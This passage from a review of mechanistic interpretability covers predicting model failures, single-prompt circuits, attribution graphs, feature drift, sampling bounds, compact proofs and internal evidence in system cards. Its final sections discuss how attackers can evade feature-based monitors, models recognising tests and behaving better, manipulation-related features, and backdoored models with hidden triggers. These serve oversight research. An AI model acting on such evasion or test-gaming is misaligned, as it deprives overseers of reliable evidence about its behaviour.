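Counterfactual simulation improved AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods, averaged over all settings. Its gain over the confidence baseline was about 0.23 on the indirect object and price tasks, where the mechanism is well understood, and 0.03 to 0.04 on the others. The tasks with the largest gains are also the ones a short program could solve, so predicting the model's errors on them has limited practical value.

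The city task gives a better reason to look inside the model. With two solved examples about Vietnam in the prompt, accuracy was 89%, and the best confidence score and counterfactual simulation had nearly the same AUC (0.933 and 0.932). With two examples about Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUC for confidence fell to 0.739, while the AUC for counterfactual simulation was almost unchanged at 0.931. Confidence seems to be less reliable on less familiar prompts, which is where a warning matters most.

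An independent test found smaller gains. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, adapted the methods of Huang and colleagues to predict whether a model's judgment of a computer program is right. They trained the predictors on programs in one programming language and tested them on another. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the best predictor was a probe that reads only the directions found to control the judgment. Its AUC was 0.09 higher than that of confidence and 0.04 higher than that of the best method that ignores causal structure. Neither gain appeared consistently in a second model, gpt-oss-20b, or when the predictors were trained on one set of programming problems and tested on another.

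The two studies also differ on which method works. Huang and colleagues found that this kind of probe usually did worse than counterfactual simulation, whereas Campos and colleagues found that the directions produced the gain and the copying added little. So the best way to use a known mechanism may depend on the task, and a researcher might not know which method to choose before seeing the new prompts.

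### Forecasting a rule from familiar inputs

These methods all require running the model on new prompts, even if they don't require correct answers. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried to predict behavior on new prompts from familiar inputs alone in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*

One study trained 270 small models to judge strings of parentheses. In the training data, a string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. Every model judged at least 99% of such strings correctly. Only strings like "))((", which have equal numbers but are badly nested, show which rule a model follows.

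Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that, on familiar strings, separate the positions where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones from the rest. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the badly nested strings, and 68% of the models that rejected most of these strings had such a head. The 96% is weaker evidence than it seems because few two-layer models relied on counting, but Li and colleagues report that attention patterns still improved the predictions after they accounted for training settings such as depth. In a second experiment, with 79 models that turn statements into questions, 76% of the models with a similar pattern followed the predicted rule, and 85% of the models that followed the rule had the pattern.

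The heads that predicted whether a model had learned the nesting rule didn't always help the model apply it. Li and colleagues ablated attention by making every head spread it evenly. This lowered accuracy on the badly nested strings in models with one kind of these heads but raised it in models with another kind, so the second kind had been interfering with the rule. A head can therefore be a good sign of what a model has learned even when an ablation shows that it hurts performance.

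Spreading the attention evenly also lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it had large effects on the badly nested ones. Testing on familiar prompts can therefore miss components that matter on new prompts. A model can also have a rule that doesn't show in its behavior on familiar prompts. Of the 30 one-layer models trained without a penalty on large weights, 18 judged the badly nested strings by their first symbol, a shortcut that would have failed on half of the invalid strings in training. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut was left over from early training and that the models suppressed it on familiar strings.

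### Failures that come from one word

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, searched for signs of failure without starting from a known mechanism. They gave GPT-2 small 300 indirect-object prompts and compared its activations on right and wrong answers, using 24,576 features from a sparse autoencoder. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys", and it was active almost only when the object was "the keys", as in "John gave the keys to". GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that object and on 19 of the other 255.

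Further tests did not support this feature as an internal explanation of the failures. Ablating it lowered accuracy on the "keys" prompts from 6.7% to 4.4% instead of restoring it. In four other runs, with new prompts generated from different random seeds, GPT-2 small still failed on at least 75% of the "keys" prompts, but a different feature ranked first each time.

The features didn't predict failure better than simpler signals did. The top 100 features had an AUC of 0.927, compared with 0.929 for the model's raw activations. The top feature alone had an AUC of 0.839. A rule that predicts failure whenever the prompt contains "keys" would do about as well as that feature, with an AUC of 0.838. It would catch 42 of the 61 failures and wrongly flag 3 of the 239 successes.

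The failures might not involve the indirect-object circuit. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted an answer as correct only if the model's first word was the right name, which happened 79.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues' figure of 99.3% measures only how often the model preferred the right name to the other one. After "John gave the keys to", GPT-2 small may write "the car" even though the circuit still favors "Mary" over "John". Comparing the two names' scores on the failed prompts would settle whether the circuit is involved.

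### What internal evidence adds to confidence

Other studies, which used activations rather than circuits to predict behavior, also found no clear improvement over using the model's confidence. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) reports that a probe for predicting when a model relies on physics shortcuts had an AUC 0.033 higher than an entropy baseline, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that in Gemma 3 27B, activations just before the answer predicted correctness slightly worse than confidence did (AUC 0.59 versus 0.62).

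The clearest exception is when a model is confidently wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.80 to 0.94 for probes and 0.44 to 0.64 for output-based methods. A model that has learned a misconception can give the wrong answer a high probability, so its confidence is a poor guide to whether the answer is true. But the probes need labeled examples for training, which researchers won't always have for the prompts they care about.

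For most uses, it makes sense to start with entropy and add an internal measure only if it improves predictions on the same prompts. There is good evidence that internal measures do so for well-understood tasks with unfamiliar prompts, as in Huang and colleagues' tests, and for questions that invite misconceptions. The evidence is weaker for arithmetic, where adding loading to entropy improved predictions slightly in the one model that de Varda and colleagues tested. These results don't show that the circuit explanations are wrong, since a correct account of how a model adds numbers might still be a poor guide to which sums it gets wrong.

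Internal evidence could be more valuable for forecasting how a model will treat a kind of prompt that nobody has tried. Entropy can't be used for this because computing it requires running the model on the prompt. Li and colleagues show that such forecasts are possible, but they had hundreds of small models from which to learn which attention patterns go with which rule. A researcher studying a single large model has no comparable population to learn from.

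## Explaining one prompt at a time

A circuit found by averaging over many prompts is a general explanation of how a model does a task, while a local explanation describes how the model produced its output on one prompt. If a model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", a local explanation covers only that sentence.

A general explanation lets a researcher draw conclusions about untested prompts from the same task if the model handles them all in the same way. The results on name order, box position and sentence structure suggest that models often don't. A local explanation doesn't need that assumption because it only supports claims about one prompt, such as that the model would have answered differently if a particular component had been switched off. The ACC++ traces of indirect-object prompts are local explanations, and other researchers have tried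 this approach on harder questions.

### Circuits for a single question

Wu and Barez (*Query Circuits*, 2026) searched for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single question. They worked mainly with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 edges, and took many of their questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects such as astronomy and marketing. Their corrupted prompt kept the four options but replaced the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" The search therefore favored edges that relate the question to the options over edges that only make the model reply with a letter.

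EAP-IG does badly when applied to one question at a time. On the astronomy questions, its circuits needed about 100,000 edges, a quarter of the model's total, to outperform random selections of edges. Using more blends of the clean and corrupted prompts didn't help. Wu and Barez give two reasons. First, an edge that carries irrelevant information can still have a large gradient on one prompt, an effect that averaging over 1,000 prompts would dilute. Second, EAP-IG scores edges one at a time, but edges can have a different effect in combination.

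The usual faithfulness score is also unreliable here, because the model's effect on a single question is often small. Wu and Barez replace it with

score = 1 − min( |m(G) − m(C)| / |m(G) − m(G′)|, 1 )

Here m(G) and m(C) are the results for the full model and the circuit on the question, and m(G′) is the full model's result on the corrupted prompt. A score of 1 means an exact match, and overshooting lowers the score as much as undershooting. On one marketing question, the model gave the right option 0.04 less probability than the average wrong one, and 0.16 less on the corrupted prompt. A circuit of 5,000 edges gave the right option 0.10 more than the average wrong one. The usual score is 0.26/0.12, or about 2.2. The new score is 0, because the circuit's result differs from the model's by 0.14, more than the 0.12 difference between the model's results on the two prompts. Since the score can't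 be negative, even random circuits average 0.1 to 0.2 on multiple-choice questions.

Averaging the edge scores over a question and nine paraphrases to reduce noise did no better than using the question alone. Wu and Barez suggest that averaging lowers the rank of edges that matter only for the original wording. They got better results by building a separate circuit from each of the ten wordings, running all ten on the original question and keeping the one with the highest score. On MMLU, this gave an average score of about 0.6 with 5,000 edges, 1.3% of the model's total. Circuits built from the question alone needed 200,000 edges to reach that score. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best of ten circuits with 5,000 edges averaged 0.4.

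The best of ten noisy attempts will look good partly by luck, because the same question is used to pick the winner and to report its score. Luck can't explain the whole result, because the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges. But with only one question, there is no other data on which to check the winner. Wu and Barez also ablated each circuit and took the poor score of the rest of the model as evidence that the circuit was necessary. However, the rest of the model also scored poorly when the ablated circuit was a bad one, so the test doesn't distinguish good circuits from bad ones.

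A test on gender bias in GPT-2 small gives better evidence that higher-scoring circuits identify more influential features. For 32 prompts on which the model strongly preferred "he" or "she", Wu and Barez switched off the gender-related features in the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten circuits. The gap between the two pronouns' probabilities started at 0.542 and fell by 0.063 with the highest-scoring circuits and 0.011 with the lowest-scoring ones, so most of the bias remained.

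Circuits for individual prompts also vary widely. On the indirect-object task, circuits built from different prompts had an average edge overlap of around 0.3, as did single-prompt circuits compared with the whole-task circuit. This overlap is far above chance. When Wu and Barez compared seven 500-edge circuits for one prompt, 66 edges appeared in all of them. The remaining differences could come from real differences in processing, such as between the two name orders, or from noise in the scores, and it's impossible to tell which from a single circuit.

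### Graphs of learned features

A list of 5,000 edges doesn't show what information passes along them. In Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build explanations from learned features, which researchers can often label. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that learns to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs using a few active features at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

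Swapping the MLPs for these features produces a replacement model, which imitates the original imperfectly. In a small 18-layer model, the two agreed on the most likely next token for 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust the replacement for each prompt. They add an error term for whatever the features miss and fix the attention weights at the values they had in the original model. The output then matches the original exactly, and the activity of each feature t, before a threshold, is a simple sum:

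activity of t = Σ_s (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

Here s runs over the earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. Each term in the sum becomes an edge in an attribution graph. The researchers then remove minor nodes and edges, and group features with similar meanings by hand.

The error terms guarantee the exact match, so it isn't evidence for the explanation. The error terms and attention weights are also specific to one prompt, so a graph can't be run on a second prompt the way a circuit can. Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to them. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph connects this answer to "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" but gives "National" almost no role, probably because that word mainly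 affects where the model attends. Similarly, a graph of an indirect-object prompt could show "Mary" being copied but not why the name movers attend to "Mary", which is what most of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found explains.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. On the Dallas prompt, the graph has a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features. Another path runs from "capital" features to features that make the model say a capital, and the two paths join to produce "Austin". The researchers labeled and grouped the features first, then changed them in the original model:

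| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" features weaken, and "Texas" features barely change |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The "California" features came from the graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", so the swap is also a small test of whether the explanation holds for a second prompt. Some swaps needed a stronger intervention to work when the new features didn't represent a US state.

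These interventions are good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses Texas as an intermediate step. But the graph also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", which look like a memorized shortcut. So even one prompt can involve two mechanisms, and a graph for Dallas can't show how much the model would rely on each for a less familiar city.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves. They say that the published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small part of what the model does. They describe the examples as proof that a mechanism exists in some context, and don't present them as typical.

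Ameisen and colleagues also tested how well the adjusted replacement model predicts the effects of interventions. One layer after a change, the replacement and the original responded in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Short paths in a graph are therefore more trustworthy than long ones.

These figures describe the method as of March 2025. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for making such graphs on open-weight models, which lets other groups test the method. Wu and Barez present query circuits partly as an alternative that doesn't depend on a replacement model, but these circuits are much harder to read because they don't use features.

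### Features trained on different text

Unlike the model's own heads and edges, learned features can miss part of what the model does on new text. This happens when the new text makes the model use directions that the features don't cover, because each feature writes in a fixed direction and the network that defines them was trained on a particular collection of text.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, measure this mismatch and call it the faithfulness gap. (It isn't the faithfulness score used for circuits.) They find the r directions in which the model's activations are largest on the new text, and the r main directions that the features can write in. If P_new and P_features are the projections onto these two sets of directions, the gap is

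gap = ‖P_new − P_features‖

The gap is 0 when the two sets cover the same space, and √(2r) when their spaces are at right angles. Suppose r is 1, so the activations on new text all lie along one line, and the features can only represent points on another line, 30 degrees away. The features then miss sin²(30°), or 25%, of the activations' squared length. Lim and colleagues prove that, in general, the avoidable part of this loss is at least one constant times the squared gap and at most another constant times it.

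They trained transcoders on one layer of GPT-2 small and one layer of Pythia-1.4B, then tested them on three kinds of new text. The table shows the gap, which can be at most 11.3 here, and an ablation score. The ablation score is the drop in the answer's logit when the 32 most important features are removed, divided by the drop when all features are removed.

| Text | GPT-2 small: gap | GPT-2 small: ablation score | Pythia-1.4B: gap | Pythia-1.4B: ablation score |
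|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training text | 5.89 | 1.01 | 7.73 | 0.75 |
| Newer web pages | 6.17 | 1.02 | 8.72 | 1.09 |
| Financial filings | 9.79 | 1.03 | 10.75 | 0.83 |
| Prompts that invite false answers | 9.97 | 0.74 | 10.46 | 1.02 |

The gap grows sharply on financial filings and on prompts that invite false answers, but for GPT-2 small it hardly grows on newer web pages. The ablation score doesn't change in step with the gap. It falls clearly only for GPT-2 small on the prompts that invite false answers, and Pythia-1.4B has its lowest score on text like its training text. Scores on different texts may not be strictly comparable, but the table is still better evidence that the directions shift than that explanations get worse when they do.

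The proposed correction uses about 2,000 activations from the new text. It rotates the features' directions to cover the space the model now uses, then adjusts each direction to reconstruct the new activations more accurately. It doesn't change which features are active on an input and takes less than three seconds on these two models. For GPT-2 small on the prompts that invite false answers, the ablation score rose from 0.74 to 0.96, compared with 0.92 for the best alternative, which needed 100 million tokens of extra training.

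Closing the gap doesn't produce that gain by itself. Rotation alone reduced the gap to 0 but lowered the ablation score to 0.44. Adjusting the directions without rotating them left most of the gap but raised the score to 0.85, about half of the full gain. The other half appeared only when the two steps were combined. The full correction also raised the score on text from the original source, from 1.01 to 1.11 in GPT-2 small, so some of the improvement probably comes from fitting the features to the particular sample. In Llama-3.1-8B, with a public sparse autoencoder, the score rose only from 0.789 to 0.794. Lim and colleagues also treat higher scores as always better, even those above 1.6. A score above 1 means that removing 32 features lowers the answer more than removing all of them does, and it isn't clear why that makes a better explanation.

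One of their examples shows how the problem could affect a local explanation. On a prompt where GPT-2 small predicts "American", three features appeared to push against nationality words before the correction (a total of −0.55) and toward them after it (+1.39), although their activity was the same. A researcher using the original features would have got the sign of their total effect wrong. But these three features were selected for having the largest effects after the correction, which favors the correction. When Lim and colleagues chose features using only the original transcoder, the average contribution to nationality words changed much less, from 1.31 to 1.39, and 94.4% of individual contributions kept their sign.

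The correction also needs a sample of the new text, which a researcher with one unexpected prompt doesn't have. But in an attribution graph, whatever the features miss goes into the error terms, so a large influence from error terms is a sign that the features fit the prompt badly. Lim and colleagues didn't study attribution graphs, though.

### From one prompt to many

A local explanation gives no evidence about other prompts until someone compares it with other local explanations. One way to do this is to group prompts before a search, as Rai and colleagues do, and another is to group ACC++ traces by name order. Ameisen and colleagues tried a third way on addition. They kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, then looked at the weights between them, which are the same for every prompt. Most of the connections made sense, and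 together they formed a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59. The weights are much harder to interpret without a restriction to one narrow kind of prompt, because unrelated features interfere with each other.

Comparing graphs by their features can underestimate or overestimate how well an explanation generalizes. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the generalization they find is only a lower bound, since different features may serve the same function on different prompts. Conversely, a shared feature may serve different functions. One of the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt responds to text about Texas law and government. Its link to law is irrelevant to finding the capital but could be what matters on another prompt.

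The time needed to read graphs limits such comparisons. Lindsey and colleagues say the overall picture in a graph usually becomes clear within one to two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. At that rate, reading 1,000 graphs would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours. Query circuits take about two minutes of computing per question, but they come without labels, so a researcher can count shared edges without being able to compare what those edges do.

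The sample would also be skewed. If researchers can understand only a quarter of the graphs, those graphs probably come from the prompts with the simplest mechanisms, and a general explanation built from them would make the model seem simpler than it is.

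## From a validated circuit to deployment inputs

Nobody can read an attribution graph for each of the millions of prompts a widely used model receives in a day. Anyone who relies on a circuit explanation in deployment therefore has to infer from the tested prompts that it also holds for untested ones.

Suppose a payment company has a language model read messages such as "Mary and John split the rent, so John sent the money to" and fill in the recipient. An evaluator finds a version of the indirect-object circuit in this model and concludes that the model will name the right person. The conclusion rests on four premises:

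1. The circuit explains how the model chooses a name on the discovery prompts.
2. Customers' messages engage the same mechanism.
3. That mechanism gives an acceptable answer on all of them.
4. Nothing else in the model overrides that answer.

### Objections to each premise

A circuit can pass its tests on the discovery prompts and still be the wrong explanation, or only part of the right one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of small models trained on group operations, a family of mathematical rules that includes modular addition. One team proposed an explanation of these models in 2023. A second team argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed in 2025 that both explanations were incomplete.

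The evaluator can reply that the argument only needs an explanation that predicts the model's answers, even if other explanations are possible. If two explanations make the same predictions on every customer message, it doesn't matter here which is right. If they disagree on a message, the evaluator can run the model on it. The best support for this premise would be predictions about individual prompts, written down before the experiment, that hold under more than one kind of ablation.

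The evidence is strongest against the second premise. In most of Rai and colleagues' comparisons, circuits failed to transfer in at least one direction, and Wu and colleagues point out that nobody can test every template.

However, a few templates may account for most of what customers write. The evaluator could collect real messages and test the circuit on each one. Wu and colleagues also suggest using the overlap between the circuits for different templates as a rough measure of confidence. If the circuits for 50 templates share most of their edges, an adjustment to those edges is more likely to work on the next template.

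The mechanism can also work as described and still give the wrong answer. After "When Mary and John met the landlord, John handed the rent to", a circuit that drops the repeated name and copies the other one will favor "Mary", but the correct answer is "the landlord". In arithmetic, the right neurons can be active but give the correct sum too little support.

An explanation helps show where to look for such failures. Someone who knows that the circuit copies names can write messages in which the recipient isn't named, just as Wang and colleagues wrote sentences in which both names repeat. Good evidence for the third premise would include the model's accuracy on prompts chosen to defeat the mechanism. The evaluator also has to decide which answers are acceptable, since the circuit doesn't determine that.

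The fourth premise is the hardest to support, because researchers usually test a circuit by ablating the rest of the model, which doesn't show what the rest does when it is running. If a message ends with "Answer only yes or no", other components could make the model score "yes" above any name. Current methods can't explain those components well enough to rule this out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from 16 million learned features. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

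Without that understanding, the evaluator can still check whether other components override the circuit's signal. One way is to run the whole model on real messages, change the signal from "Mary" to "John", and check whether the answer changes to match. Yao and colleagues did this for verbs and found a weakness when an adverb came before the verb. If the answer follows the signal across a random sample of messages, other components rarely override it on messages of that kind.

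The argument is useful even if the last three premises fail on some messages. If the explanation is right and each of the three fails on at most 1% of messages, the model gives a bad answer on at most 3%. The evaluator then has to measure how often each premise fails.

### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose the evaluator draws 300 messages at random from those customers send, and the model answers all of them acceptably. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which is about 4.9% for p = 1%. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%.

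At 10 million messages a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 100,000 failures a day. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but 300 tests can't show that. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, if none of them fail. To show that the model fails on no more than one message in a million, or ten a day, the evaluator would need about 3 million tests without a failure, each with a checked answer.

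The calculation also assumes that the evaluator draws messages in the same proportions as customers send them, but most circuit studies generate their prompts from a few templates. If the evaluator generates 300 prompts from 15 templates, and the model either handles a template or doesn't, the prompts amount to only 15 tests. Solving (1 − p)^15 = 0.05 then gives a bound of about 18%. Even that bound holds only if the templates were chosen at random, and Wang and colleagues wrote their 15 by hand.

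Writing more templates doesn't help if all of them miss the same kinds of messages. If 5% of customers mix two languages or misspell names, and the model fails on half of their messages, the overall failure rate is 2.5%, or 250,000 messages a day. An evaluator who writes only tidy English sentences will see none of these failures.

The bound also applies only to the period in which the evaluator collected the messages. It does not hold against someone trying to redirect a payment, who will look for a wording on which the model fails and use it repeatedly.

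The evaluator could run all these tests without knowing anything about the circuit, so a circuit explanation is worth the effort only if it adds something, such as a warning on the rare messages that sampling misses. Without testing every template, the evaluator can still make a weaker claim by limiting it to certain prompts, checking each message as it arrives, or proving something about every input in a small domain.

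### Limiting the claim

The simplest option is to state which prompts the claim covers. For example, the evaluator might claim that the circuit recovers at least 80% of the model's logit difference on English sentences that join two names with "and" and then repeat one of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends similar wording for safety claims. Researchers who search a model for a deception circuit without finding one should report that they found none among, say, the edges with the top 10% of attribution scores, not that none exists.

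A company can sometimes restrict its inputs to prompts that a circuit claim covers, for instance by having customers fill in a form that produces a fixed sentence. Wang and colleagues' 15 templates, two name orders and 100 names give 15 × 2 × 100 × 99 = 297,000 combinations, not counting different places and objects. An evaluator could run the model on all of them, which would establish how it behaves on those prompts more firmly than any circuit could.

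A model may not treat all the prompts in a category alike. The indirect-object task, for example, gives no reason to expect GPT-2 small's failures on prompts about "the keys". Each stated scope therefore needs to be tested on its own random sample, drawn from all the prompts its description allows.

A user also has to be able to check whether a prompt fits the description before relying on the answer. Reading the prompt is enough to check for "English sentences with two names", but checking for "prompts that engage the same circuit", the definition of a task that Wu and colleagues propose, requires looking inside the model.

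### Checking each message as it arrives

An alternative is to measure, for each message, whether the model is using the known mechanism, and to send the message to a person if it isn't. The arithmetic experiment by de Varda and colleagues is close to a working example, though it predicted failure better than success. They suggest, but haven't tested, applying the method wherever a model is much better in one format than another. For instance, models write better Python than OCaml, so researchers could find a circuit on Python tasks and check whether OCaml tasks engage it.

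Even an accurate check can require a lot of human review at scale. Suppose that 1% of 10 million daily messages bypass the mechanism, and the check catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It would miss 10,000 messages that bypass the mechanism. It would flag 90,000 messages correctly and 198,000 by mistake, so the company would need enough staff to read 288,000 messages a day.

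Mechanistic anomaly detection could also do this check without an explanation. A monitor learns what a model's internal activity normally looks like and flags cases where the model seems to reach an answer for unusual reasons. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, this would require better ways of dividing a network into mechanisms. Sparse autoencoders show which features are active, but not the mechanisms, which are in the model's weights.

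Many proposed monitors look for a harmful mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a hypothetical monitor that pauses the model when features for explosives activate features for potassium nitrate. Attackers who know which features it watches can try to write prompts that don't activate them. If they succeed, the monitor will miss the harmful answer, and there will be no sign that it failed.

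A check for a known good mechanism should be harder to evade in this way, because a prompt that avoids the mechanism triggers the alarm. To evade it, an attacker would need a prompt that engages the mechanism while something else in the model overrides it. So the check supports the second premise but not the fourth.

Any such monitor can also become less accurate as inputs change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends measuring its performance on live data throughout deployment, combining it with safeguards that check the model's outputs, and switching to cautious responses if the monitor stops working.

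### Proving accuracy over every input

Sampling and monitoring leave some inputs untested or misjudged. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a domain, and an explanation of the model can make the proof much shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 small models trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model had one layer, one attention head and no MLP.

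There are 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so the researchers could run each model on all of them. The average accuracy was 99.92%. Running every input already counts as a proof, but a long one, and it would become impractical with longer lists or more numbers.

They then worked out how the models solve the task. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so for the input 60, 59, 59, 59 the head puts about 53% of its attention on 60 and 47% on the three 59s combined. The model favors 60 only slightly, and on inputs like this one the parts of the model that the explanation leaves out could change the answer.

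Gross and colleagues turned the explanation into a guarantee by assigning the unexplained parts of the model the values least favorable to the right answer, rather than ablating them in one of the usual ways. If the right answer still scores highest, the model must get that input right.

They wrote 102 versions of the proof, which use the explanation to different degrees. One of the shorter versions relies on a property of one-layer attention models that makes it enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers. For the input 10, 25, 60, 3, the proof checks inputs that have 60 as the largest number, end in 3 and otherwise contain copies of only one other number from the list. Even shorter versions replace parts of the model with simple approximations. The table shows the approximate amount of computation and the accuracy that each proof guarantees, averaged over the 151 models:

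| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also replace two parts of the model with simple approximations | 2 million | 28.3% |

The model is equally accurate in every row, and only the guarantee gets weaker. Some versions that bounded the leftover errors more crudely guaranteed only 0.0003% accuracy. Each approximation was close, but the worst possible combination of their errors was far larger than the actual error. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to using the method on larger models. They suggest estimating the typical case instead, though the result would no longer be a strict proof.

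The proofs can also be used to grade explanations. Among the shorter proofs, the guarantee tended to be stronger for models that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends grading explanations this way because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity. Unlike an average faithfulness score, a proof of this kind must account for the worst case.

For this toy task, 300 random tests without a failure would limit the failure rate to about 1%, compared with 4.7% for the proof of 95.3% accuracy. But the sampling bound comes with 95% confidence, while the proof's bound is certain. Because the proof works case by case, it could also identify particular inputs on which the answer is guaranteed to be right, which random sampling can't do.

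Language models are far from this setting. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens. A proof also needs a formal definition of the right answer, which exists for finding the largest number but not for most requests that people type. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* says that verifying large, general systems would require understanding well beyond what current methods provide, and that systems acting in the world would also require a model of their environment. De Varda and colleagues regard formal guarantees as the ultimate requirement for high-stakes uses and say their own work is far from providing them.

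### Internal evidence in system cards and safety cases

AI developers already use internal evidence when they decide whether to release a model, though for claims quite different from the payment company's. They publish some of this evidence in system cards, which describe a model and the tests its developer ran. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes an assessment of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), part of which tests the model in unusual and extreme scenarios.

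On Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, the company's researchers describe a method they used to produce written explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations. The training rewards explanations that make it possible to reconstruct the activations, but doesn't directly reward readability or faithfulness. The researchers present case studies, many from their pre-release alignment assessment of the model, which they checked with other interpretability techniques, variations of the prompts and searches of the training data. They claim that the explanations reveal information the activations contain, such as a user's likely occupation, which is a narrower claim than saying how the model uses that information.

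Anthropic went further with a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the model's system card, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, then used gradients to find the features that most affected the model's behavior. These included features labeled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". The autoencoder came from a snapshot of the model taken after its main training, so a feature might not work the same way in a later version. According to *Section 4b* of the summary, the card presents this evidence alongside behavioral tests, such as whether the model rates transcripts higher when it believes Claude wrote them.

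Test prompts that look just like customers' messages still aren't a fair sample if the model recognizes the test and behaves better in it than in actual use. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, explains that Anthropic looked for signs in the activations that the model had recognized a test without saying so, then suppressed those representations to see whether the behavior changed. This directly tests whether evaluation prompts and deployment inputs engage the same mechanism. If the behavior stays the same, that is some evidence that recognizing the test made no difference, provided that the researchers found and suppressed all the relevant representations.

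This kind of evidence is better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. If a feature for manipulation is active in one transcript, and suppressing it changes what the model does, then the model can behave manipulatively for that reason in at least one case. Finding no such feature is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a hypothetical team that examines the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behavior, finds none that cause deception and concludes that the model is safe, although a feature with a harmless label could be contributing to deception. Replacement models have the same problem, because the original may have a mechanism that its replacement lacks.

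A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites a 2024 proposal by Grosse to include evidence from learned features in safety cases, to help detect sabotage or deception before deployment. It is hard to show that the features capture every worrying pattern of reasoning. Some researchers hope eventually to claim that a model contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately behave badly. According to the review, a strong version of this claim would need substantial progress, but narrower claims, such as that a model has no mechanism related to bioweapons, might become possible sooner.

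The same review argues for using imperfect evidence now. Evaluators don't need to understand a whole network to benefit from a feature that tends to be active when a model deceives someone. Even if they can't tell whether the feature causes deception or only responds to it, they can use it to choose which transcripts to read and which prompts to try next. Internal evidence can also reveal problems that behavioral tests miss. A 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues used activations to detect bad behavior in models trained to misbehave only when a hidden trigger appears.

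Others doubt that internal evidence adds much to tests of behavior. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* itself reports that interpretability methods have not proved consistently useful in fair comparisons with simpler ones. It also reports that researchers have chosen circuit tasks partly because they are easy to study. More recently, *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that AI agents investigating other models gained no clear advantage from tools that translate activations into language.

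Both sides could be right, because they have different uses in mind. A feature that leads an evaluator to the right transcript is useful even if it is active in only a tenth of the cases of deception, but a safety case that relies on the feature being inactive would miss the other nine-tenths. So far, the features in system cards have mostly been used to find transcripts, where a mislabeled feature wastes an hour of reading.
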